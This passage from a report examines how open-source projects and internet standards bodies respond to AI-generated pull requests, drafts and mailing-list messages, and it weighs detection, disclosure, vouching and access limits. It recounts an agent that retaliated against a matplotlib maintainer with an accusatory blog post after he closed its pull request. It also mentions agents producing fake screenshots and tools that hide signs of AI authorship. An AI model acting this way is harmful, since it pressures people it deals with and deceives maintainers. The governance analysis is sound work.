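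Of the four types, this one depends most on detection. An agent that signs honestly is the first to be rejected, while one with good style instructions has a fair chance of getting through. The policy sensibly aims to make people write to maintainers in their own words, and it welcomes imperfect English. Some projects pursue that aim without forbidding disclosure. web-platform-tests' *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* encourages people to disclose AI help with code, and requires them to label any AI text in discussions and fold it away from the main text.

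### When maintainers guess wrong

The "no notes" policy includes an advance apology to people whose honest work a maintainer closes by mistake. Such mistakes probably happen already. Raskin and colleagues read the discussions of 1,779 pull requests from their sample. In 117 cases the maintainer's only stated reason was that the work looked like AI, and bots gave that reason in another 54. Maintainers gave no reason in 439. Only seven cases involved an explicit trace, such as an AI's signature on a commit.

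Contributors protested the labels on about 4% of the pull requests. Raskin and colleagues take this as partial reassurance that the labels were mostly right. The reassurance is weak, because a beginner may leave without protesting when a stranger calls their first contribution slop. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey of people whose pull requests had been rejected, in which about 30% said the experience had discouraged them. A person who leaves without replying also looks the same as an agent that nobody is monitoring.

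A maintainer who judges 700 human contributors by their prose would wrongly suspect 28 of them, even with the 4% error rate of Russell and colleagues' experienced readers. Maintainers may do worse, because pull requests are usually shorter than articles.

Some projects avoid arguing about authorship by asking for other evidence, such as proof that the contributor tested the change. Raskin and colleagues describe a bot for the browser extension Refined GitHub that closes a suspicious pull request but invites a human author who tested the change to attach a screenshot or video. A person can do this in a minute. An agent might manage it too, and Afroz and colleagues quote a mentor who received AI-generated screenshots of an interface that didn't exist.

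Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience with code review, and found that they didn't reject contributions simply for involving AI. They looked for a limited change, a reason for it, evidence of testing, and someone who would answer questions and maintain the code later. But these are stated preferences, and the 117 pull requests that maintainers flagged on appearance alone suggest that tired reviewers sometimes use a simpler rule.

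### The matplotlib dispute

In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request at matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, proposing a small speed improvement in response to a "good first issue". Willison (2026) thought the pull request was clearly AI-generated, and noticed that the account's profile had crab, shrimp and lobster emojis, which users of the agent software OpenClaw favour. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

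The agent complained in a post, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, that nothing was wrong with its code and that Shambaugh had closed the submission because he didn't welcome AI agents. Shambaugh explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in any new code. He had also spent longer writing up the issue and measuring the possible gain than the fix itself would have taken, so that a beginner could learn from it, and he thought that effort would be wasted on an agent.

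The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to merge, regardless of who wrote it. One reader of Shambaugh's blog argued that he could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code for that reason. Another replied that a human beginner would at least have learned something from the rejection. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent.

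Nobody knew at first who was running the agent, and its operator eventually came forward anonymously. According to Longterm Wiki, which summarises Shambaugh's later post, the operator had neither asked for the blog post nor reviewed it, and left the agent running for six days after it appeared. The operator has an interest in people believing this account, and 404 Media was sceptical about how independent such agents are.

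Matplotlib's rule worked here because the agent was easy to recognise. If its profile had shown a student with an ordinary name and no crab imagery, Shambaugh would probably have reviewed the pull request patiently, as he would a beginner's. The code would still have failed on its merits, but he would have spent the teaching time he wanted to save, and nobody would have known the contributor was an agent.

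### Measures that work without detection

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about what projects could do, then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each of 11 measures. The table shows eight of the measures.

| Measure | Likely or very likely to adopt it |
|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests before anyone reviews the code | 73% |
| Closing submissions with obvious problems, such as drastic rewrites | 71% |
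| Making contributors show that they understand the change | 67% |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | 63% |
| Requiring a plan or permission before review | 62% |
| Extra checks on new accounts, very large changes or sudden bursts | 58% |
| Using AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% |
| Requiring verified identity or a trusted member's endorsement | 39% |

Only the disclosure rule requires anyone to say whether AI wrote the code. But the figures measure what people say they would do, not whether it works.

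When maintainers ask contributors to explain a change in writing, the answer shows only that someone or something can explain the code, not that a person understands it. Agents already answer review comments, as the maintainer of the list of MCP servers found. A video call would be harder for an agent to pass, but it would take up the maintainer's time and put off people who are shy, live in a distant time zone or speak little English. Asking for a written explanation is still useful, because a contributor with a careless agent may send back a wrong one.

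Requiring contributors to get permission first can save maintainers a lot of work, depending on how a project does it. Two thirds of the pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' sample already linked to an issue, so asking for a link wouldn't have stopped them. In *AI_POLICY.md*, McGugan (2026) asks for a link to a discussion in which he has already approved the solution. An agent can ask for approval too, but then he only has to read a paragraph before deciding whether to look at any code.

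Limits on submissions reduce the damage one account can do. In March 2026, the developers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, decided that new contributors could have only one pull request open at a time. The 1,786 pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' sample came from 1,074 accounts, most of which sent only one. A per-account limit could have prevented at most 712 of them, or 40%, by stopping every account after its first. A limit on open pull requests would have prevented fewer, since maintainers typically closed these within about six hours, which freed the slot. McGugan's impression that a small number of people send most of the slop may be right for his projects, but it doesn't fit this sample.

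### Vouching

Ghostty's founder, Mitchell Hashimoto, began requiring contributors to disclose AI use in August 2025. In January 2026 he reported that the number of bad pull requests had grown about tenfold, and he tightened the rules. Since February, according to CodeNote, a first-time contributor has had to write a short request and get a maintainer's approval, or a bot closes the pull request.

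The request has to be in the contributor's own words, "not written by AI", so this step still depends partly on detection, and an agent that sounds human could pass it. But a maintainer can read a short request in a minute and might need an hour for a large patch, so each attempt takes less of the project's time. Approval is also tied to an account, so an approved contributor has something to lose.

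Ghostty's *AI POLICY* adds a public list of people who have sent bad AI work. The project blocks their future contributions, and other projects may use the list, which makes the penalty heavier than a ban from a single project. It also makes mistakes worse, because someone wrongly listed could be shut out of other projects too. An operator with a disposable account could avoid the block by opening another.

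None of these studies measured whether vouching reduces the number of bad submissions or how many good contributors it turns away. The 39% support in the survey suggests that most projects aren't ready to try it.

### Removing the reward

The best evidence of an effect comes from curl, whose reward programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws in six years. The project ended the payments in January 2026, and by April its founder, Daniel Stenberg, reported that the flood of reports had visibly settled, according to CodeNote. Ending the payments may not explain the whole improvement, because the project had also moved its reports to another platform and then back, and it now took reporters' reputations into account. Most pull requests don't earn money anyway. Some of the maintainers in Afroz and colleagues' sources think that contributors want an impressive GitHub profile for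 job applications, a reward that a project can't easily take away.

AI reviewers, which nearly half of the practitioners would use, may add to maintainers' work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer in 2025. Pull requests and maintainers' workload both rose sharply at first. Later, human contributions fell, but the increase in bot contributions persisted. Reviews of human pull requests became more efficient, but bot pull requests took longer to review and merge.

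### Closing the door

Some projects keep out disguised agents by refusing pull requests from everyone outside the project. Ladybird closed all its open public pull requests and offers outsiders no other way to submit code. The drawing tool tldraw has automatically closed outside pull requests since January 2026. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, had noticed that outsiders were feeding rough issues generated by his own Claude Code command into their AI tools and submitting misguided fixes. GitHub now lets any project turn off pull requests or limit them to approved collaborators.

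Closing pull requests to outsiders doesn't end the problem of identifying authors, because Ladybird still wants bug reports, test results and security reports from the public, and an agent can write all of these. A disguised agent can still waste a maintainer's time, but it can't get its own code into the browser through a pull request.

Restrictions on contributions mostly affect people at the edge of a project. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors but only 1.7% of commits. A project that shuts them out therefore loses very little code, but it may lose future maintainers, many of whom start with a small patch. Kling acknowledges that many of Ladybird's developers came to open source this way. Afroz and colleagues call this a trap, because the restrictions protect reviewers' time now but cut off the people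 who would later share the work.

Ghostty's maintainers offer to help junior developers learn if they don't use AI, and apologise that other people's misuse of it has made this condition necessary. But when a new account sends a clumsy, friendly first request, a maintainer usually has to take the writer's word that they didn't use AI.

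## How do standards bodies deal with machine-written drafts and messages?

Standards bodies can't test most of what people send them the way a software maintainer can run a stranger's code, because a standard is an agreement and succeeds only if the people who build and use the technology accept it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's protocols this way, has no formal membership. Anyone can join its mailing lists or post an Internet-Draft, a proposal that expires after six months unless renewed. Working groups adopt some of these drafts, and the IETF publishes the finished documents as RFCs.

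Working groups decide by "rough consensus", which means most participants agree and the group has dealt with the objections, even if some people still disagree. The chair declares consensus without counting votes. In *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, slides for the IETF's July 2026 meeting in Vienna, Nottingham adds that good arguments, not floods of "+1" messages, should persuade a group.

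In principle, an objection from an agent counts as much as the same objection from a person, and it may well be correct, but a chair also needs to know who holds a view. Suppose eight accounts support a design and four oppose it. If one operator runs five of the eight, the group is split four to four, and a chair who trusts the mailing list may declare a consensus that doesn't exist. People can also change their minds, accept a compromise and build the protocol at their own companies, while an agent set to argue one side may do none of that.

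Mailing list messages also take up more of a group's time than pull requests, because everyone on the list receives them. If an agent writes an email in a minute and 200 subscribers each spend three minutes reading it, the group loses ten hours.

### The February thread

On 7 February 2026 Nick Hilliard complained on the IETF's general mailing list about "AI slop emails" in his working groups. He said the messages were badly thought through and looked pasted from a chatbot, and that when people pointed out the errors, the senders replied with oddly polite emails that either admitted the misunderstanding or denied it. He expected the people who write their own replies to burn out, and asked whether the IETF had any guidelines. Moriarty (2026) replied that she tells her students she can't be the first person to read their assignments, because AI-generated work that nobody has read usually takes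 her much longer to assess. She also wanted to hear from the IETF's leadership about guidelines.

The thread grew to more than 80 messages, nearly half of them in a branch about disclosure that Brian Carpenter started. Bob Hinden liked the idea of requiring authors to say when they had used AI to write an Internet-Draft, but probably not for emails. John Levine expected the people whose drafts suffered most from AI to lie about it. He thought some would not know enough English to understand the rule, and others would have a reason to cheat, such as an employer who pays a bonus for each published RFC. He still thought the IETF could ask for disclosure, but should prepare for people not to comply.

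In an email, Orie (2026) said he had used a lot of AI on a draft at an IETF hackathon and thought it showed. He suggested that such drafts include a section naming the agents that helped write them, and ended by noting that he had used no AI for the email.

Levine's objection is strong because the authors who would follow a disclosure rule, like Orie, already give readers little trouble. The rule would do least about the people who prompted it. It could still help, because a chair who catches someone in a false declaration can act on a clear breach without arguing about whether the prose was bad.

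By May, Carpenter had included guidelines on disclosure in a draft of his own. *Guidelines for Ethics of RFC Authorship* (Carpenter, 2026) covers AI use in preparing documents and who should count as an author. The groups that publish RFCs could apply the guidelines or replace them with their own.

### Floods of drafts and apparent bots

Nottingham's slides, presented five months after the thread began, describe a worse problem. He reports that AI-generated drafts are flooding working groups, participants are sending long AI-assisted messages, and some partly or fully autonomous bots seem to be taking part. He gives no counts, so it's unclear how many groups this affects. He also thinks that the effort of writing a draft and regular activity on a mailing list are now weaker signs of commitment.

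Nottingham uses AI himself and lists good reasons to, including translation and catching up on a long discussion. He worries because the IETF's authority comes from its participants' expertise, and its openness used to be safe partly because taking part was hard work. He quotes Jon Peterson, who sees a "direct and obvious threat" to the IETF's motto, "rough consensus and running code".

He has also written a skill that tells agents how to help someone contribute. The agent drafts the text, but the person sends it and must understand it well enough to defend it. The agent should write tersely and without filler, cite only real sources, and disclose that AI was involved and how closely a person supervised it. Unlike Chen's *Humanizer*, the skill combines style instructions with a disclosure instruction. That would suit an honest participant, but anyone can delete the disclosure rule and keep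 the rest.

He ends with questions for the IETF:

- Is it disruptive conduct to point a model at a mailing list and have it argue a point by itself?
- Is it harassment to announce that you think another participant is a bot and will ignore them?
- What if that participant is a person who uses AI carelessly?

The second and third questions are hard because readers make mistakes, and a false accusation on a public list stays in the archive under the accused person's name.

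### A reader and a writer who disagree

Chong Feng told an IETF list that he used AI to express ideas he had worked out himself. Stephen Farrell decided that a model had written Feng's messages and stopped engaging. The dispute led them to publish a joint draft in August 2026, *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026), in which each sets out his side.

Farrell notices signs of AI use in a message's wording, such as excessive praise ("You've asked exactly the right question..."), geometric terms like "seam" and "dimensions", and long, dense text. He also notices behavior that can give an agent away on GitHub too, such as replying faster than a person could write and not asking what others mean. Farrell considers it rational to treat a message as spam if the reader thinks a model wrote most of it, even when the sender is a known, real engineer, because the reader can't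 be confident of talking to the sender at all. But he accepts that ignoring such messages won't work if AI use becomes common or the signs disappear.

Feng speaks English as a second language and works in several IETF groups. An AI assistant scans his mail for relevant threads, but he reads the original messages and forms his own opinion. He may then ask the AI for the best counterargument. Once he has settled on a position, the AI drafts the English, and he sends the draft back, sometimes several times, until it expresses what he means. The drafts tend to hedge between positions when he wants to commit to one. He sends every message himself and takes responsibility for it. He considers it unacceptable to ask a model what position to take and then sign the answer.

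Feng's account of his workflow is detailed and plausible, but a reader who receives only the finished email can't check it. Farrell and Feng agree that careful AI-assisted writing can look much the same as text that replaces thinking, which harms responsible users as well as readers.

Farrell and Feng disagree on whether it would be good or bad overall if AI-assisted messages carried no visible signs, and their draft doesn't give either argument. Feng's half does contain much of the case for it. Readers would no longer discard messages for being polished, and engineers writing in a second language would get a hearing. Feng is also developing an agent, Odyssey, that learns his interests, reasoning and past positions so that its prose comes closer to what he would write unaided. He considers the result more truly his own. Odyssey would also remove many of the signs Farrell relies on, much as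 a humanizer would.

Stock phrases show only that a model chose the words, which is as true of Feng's emails as of an email nobody thought about. Without these phrases, readers would therefore lose little evidence about whether the sender holds the view, which is what they care about. But they would lose a reason to look harder at particular messages, so they would have to look harder at all of them. Impossible speed and missing questions are better evidence that nobody is thinking, and style rules don't normally change them.

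Farrell and Feng record other points raised on the list. One poster found AI use in discussion less honest than AI use in drafts, though Hinden would probably not require disclosure in discussion. Another predicted that declarations would become like cookie banners, so common that nobody reads them. A third suggested giving participants' agents writing guidance, such as putting the main point first and avoiding jargon. That would make messages easier to read, but the IETF would then be helping to remove signs that a machine wrote them.

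Farrell and Feng tentatively recommend that people form a position before using AI, check that the output reflects it, and describe their workflow openly. They also suggest that readers feel free to ask senders on the list about their use of AI, as long as they don't accuse them. They recommend more firmly that the IETF write guidelines, because otherwise confidence in email discussion "may evaporate".

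Their draft does not bind the IETF, and no working group had adopted it when they posted it in August. At the IETF's July 2026 plenary, the chair, Roman Danyliw, reported that the steering group had issued no new statements since the previous meeting. He did announce a new moderation process, RFC 9945, and six volunteers to run it, who first had to write procedures for the community to comment on and the steering group to approve. These volunteers may end up handling Nottingham's questions about conduct. The IETF does not seem to have adopted an organization-wide rule on AI in discussions since then, including for IETF 127, scheduled for San Francisco in November.

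### Three other approaches

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, treats using a language model as a personal choice and makes whoever uses one responsible for the result. In March 2026, its Advisory Board, an elected group that advises the staff, published *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work*. A sceptic and an optimist wrote it together, according to W3C's *Advisory Board publishes Position Statement on AI in Standards Work*. The statement describes AI as useful for demos, tests, spellchecking and thinking of names. It also lists risks, including subtle errors, leaks of confidential material and "second-hand burdening", in which people automate long arguments that others then have to read.

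Like webpack's policy, this principle doesn't depend on detection, but it does depend on the sender having something to lose. Participants in W3C working groups mostly represent member organisations, so a sender usually has an employer and a reputation at stake. The IETF can't assume that about a sender with a new email address. The note is also only the Advisory Board's view, and neither W3C nor its members have endorsed it.

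ESTA, a trade body that writes standards for stage and entertainment technology, took the opposite approach in January. Its *Policy on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) bans AI from drafting, public comments and votes. Participants may not submit a draft standard to an AI tool "for any purpose whatsoever", which, read literally, stops someone reading in a second language from having a model translate it.

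ESTA calls compliance "inherently trust-based", but if someone suspects AI use, it asks for an explanation and looks for "AI fingerprints", which it defines as patterns that positively identify text as AI-generated. It may use people, software and websites to look for them. If it finds any, it irrevocably dismisses the comment or vote, though the participant can appeal.

No known pattern identifies AI text with that certainty. ESTA's policy would catch a participant who pasted in a chatbot's paragraph but often miss one who used a good humanizer. Much of what it forbids leaves no trace in the text, such as asking a model to explain a clause and then writing the comment by hand. Someone who wrote unaided and gets flagged has little evidence for an appeal beyond earlier drafts. The penalty can also harm the standard. If a model helped someone find a safety problem in a stage-lighting standard,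 ESTA would dismiss the objection and the problem would remain.

The regional internet registries, which distribute internet addresses, have also begun to discuss machine-written text. Their communities make policy at open meetings and on mailing lists, overwhelmingly in English. *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), a personal opinion post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry, argues that AI could help the many participants for whom English is a second language. The author thinks opinion has moved within two years from a strong presumption against AI text towards seeing a possible net benefit.

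Under the post's proposal, authors would disclose AI drafting or translation so that readers can choose whether to engage. Readers who avoid such text may miss good ideas. Disclosure can also hurt authors, since Farrell stopped engaging with Feng after Feng had been open about his methods. As in open-source projects, this gives others a reason not to disclose their AI use.

### A label inside the web page

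Some people are trying to standardise disclosure itself. In January 2026, Weekly (2026) proposed an HTML attribute, `ai-disclosure`, which an author could attach to any part of a web page, so that a human-written article and an AI-generated sidebar could carry different labels. Search Engine Journal explains the attribute's four values as follows. The examples are illustrative.

| Value | Meaning | Example |
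|---|---|---|
| `none` | No AI involvement | A column its author typed unaided |
| `ai-assisted` | A person wrote it and AI edited or refined it | The same column after a model tidied the grammar |
| `ai-generated` | AI wrote it with human prompting, review or both | A summary that an editor requested |
| `autonomous` | AI wrote it without human oversight | Match reports that an agent posts by itself |

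A separate tag for the whole page adds a fifth value, `mixed`. The values follow those in *AI Content Disclosure Header* (Abaris, 2026), which proposes a label that a web server would send with a page.

These categories don't quite match the distinctions that matter to readers. An editor who checked every fact in a generated article and one who typed a prompt and read nothing could both choose `ai-generated`, although EU law treats reviewed articles differently. Feng's emails would also be hard to label, because the ideas are his, which suggests `ai-assisted`, but a model writes the English, which suggests `ai-generated`. The second label would group him with people whose ideas also come from a model.

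Weekly describes the attribute as a voluntary declaration that complements signed provenance records. It is neither signed nor checked, so a site full of humanized articles can leave it out or set it to `none`, and a browser couldn't tell. It is mainly useful for honest publishers, because search engines, browsers or researchers could read their labels automatically. A publisher who writes `none` on generated text is at least making an explicit false claim, unlike one who leaves out the label.

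The proposal is at an early stage. Weekly and four other supporters proposed W3C's *AI Content Disclosure Community Group* in February, and the group planned its first public call for 11 May. W3C hosts the group but doesn't endorse its work. By July the group's mailing list held 15 messages, according to W3C's *public-ai-content-disclosure@w3.org Mail Archives* (2026), and a post on the blog shkspr.mobi found little public movement. Weekly has asked the makers of Firefox and Safari for their positions.

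### Slower safeguards

Some protections against machine-written contributions work without labels or detectors. Nottingham suggests that groups might discount new drafts until they have agreed on the use cases, the problems a standard should solve. Suppose a group receives 30 drafts that each take an hour to read. If authors first had to send a one-paragraph use case that took five minutes to read, the group could read all 30 use cases in two and a half hours. If it accepted four and read only those drafts, the total would be six and a half hours instead of 30.

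Like asking for approval before a pull request, this reduces the work created by a flood of submissions but doesn't stop the flood. It shuts out people with a problem that nobody else on the list has yet. An engineer from a small network might persuade a group with a finished design but fail to interest it with a one-paragraph description.

Long acquaintance is another protection, and several people on the IETF list said they judge messages partly by knowing the sender's voice. But newcomers have no such history, and people with good English and good connections already had an easier time. Acquaintance also can't settle whose thinking a message contains. Farrell knew that Feng was real and still couldn't tell how much of the thinking was Feng's. If a known participant switches to a new model, their voice may also change overnight for reasons unrelated to their views.

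Meetings test understanding more directly, because someone who sent a draft has to answer questions about it on the spot, and a person who never understood the text will usually struggle. Farrell and Feng record one poster who counted meetings and the IETF's slow progress as "self-defense" mechanisms, because AI use is easier to spot over a long period. A single video call is weaker evidence of understanding than an in-person meeting, because a participant can read out a model's answers from a screen off camera.

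In-person meetings also leave out most of the community. About 1,900 people attended the Vienna meeting, the largest turnout since 2000, but Danyliw put the number of email addresses active across the IETF at about 50,000. In a community survey, about half of participants had never attended a main meeting, and some of those who had may not have been able or willing to go to the next one. The IETF Administration LLC, which arranges the meetings, kept IETF 127 in San Francisco after hearing participants' concerns. The committee that selects the IETF's leaders planned many of its interviews online because it expected some people not to travel. Second-language speakers who do attend have to defend their drafts in spoken English, without the help that lets Feng write his.
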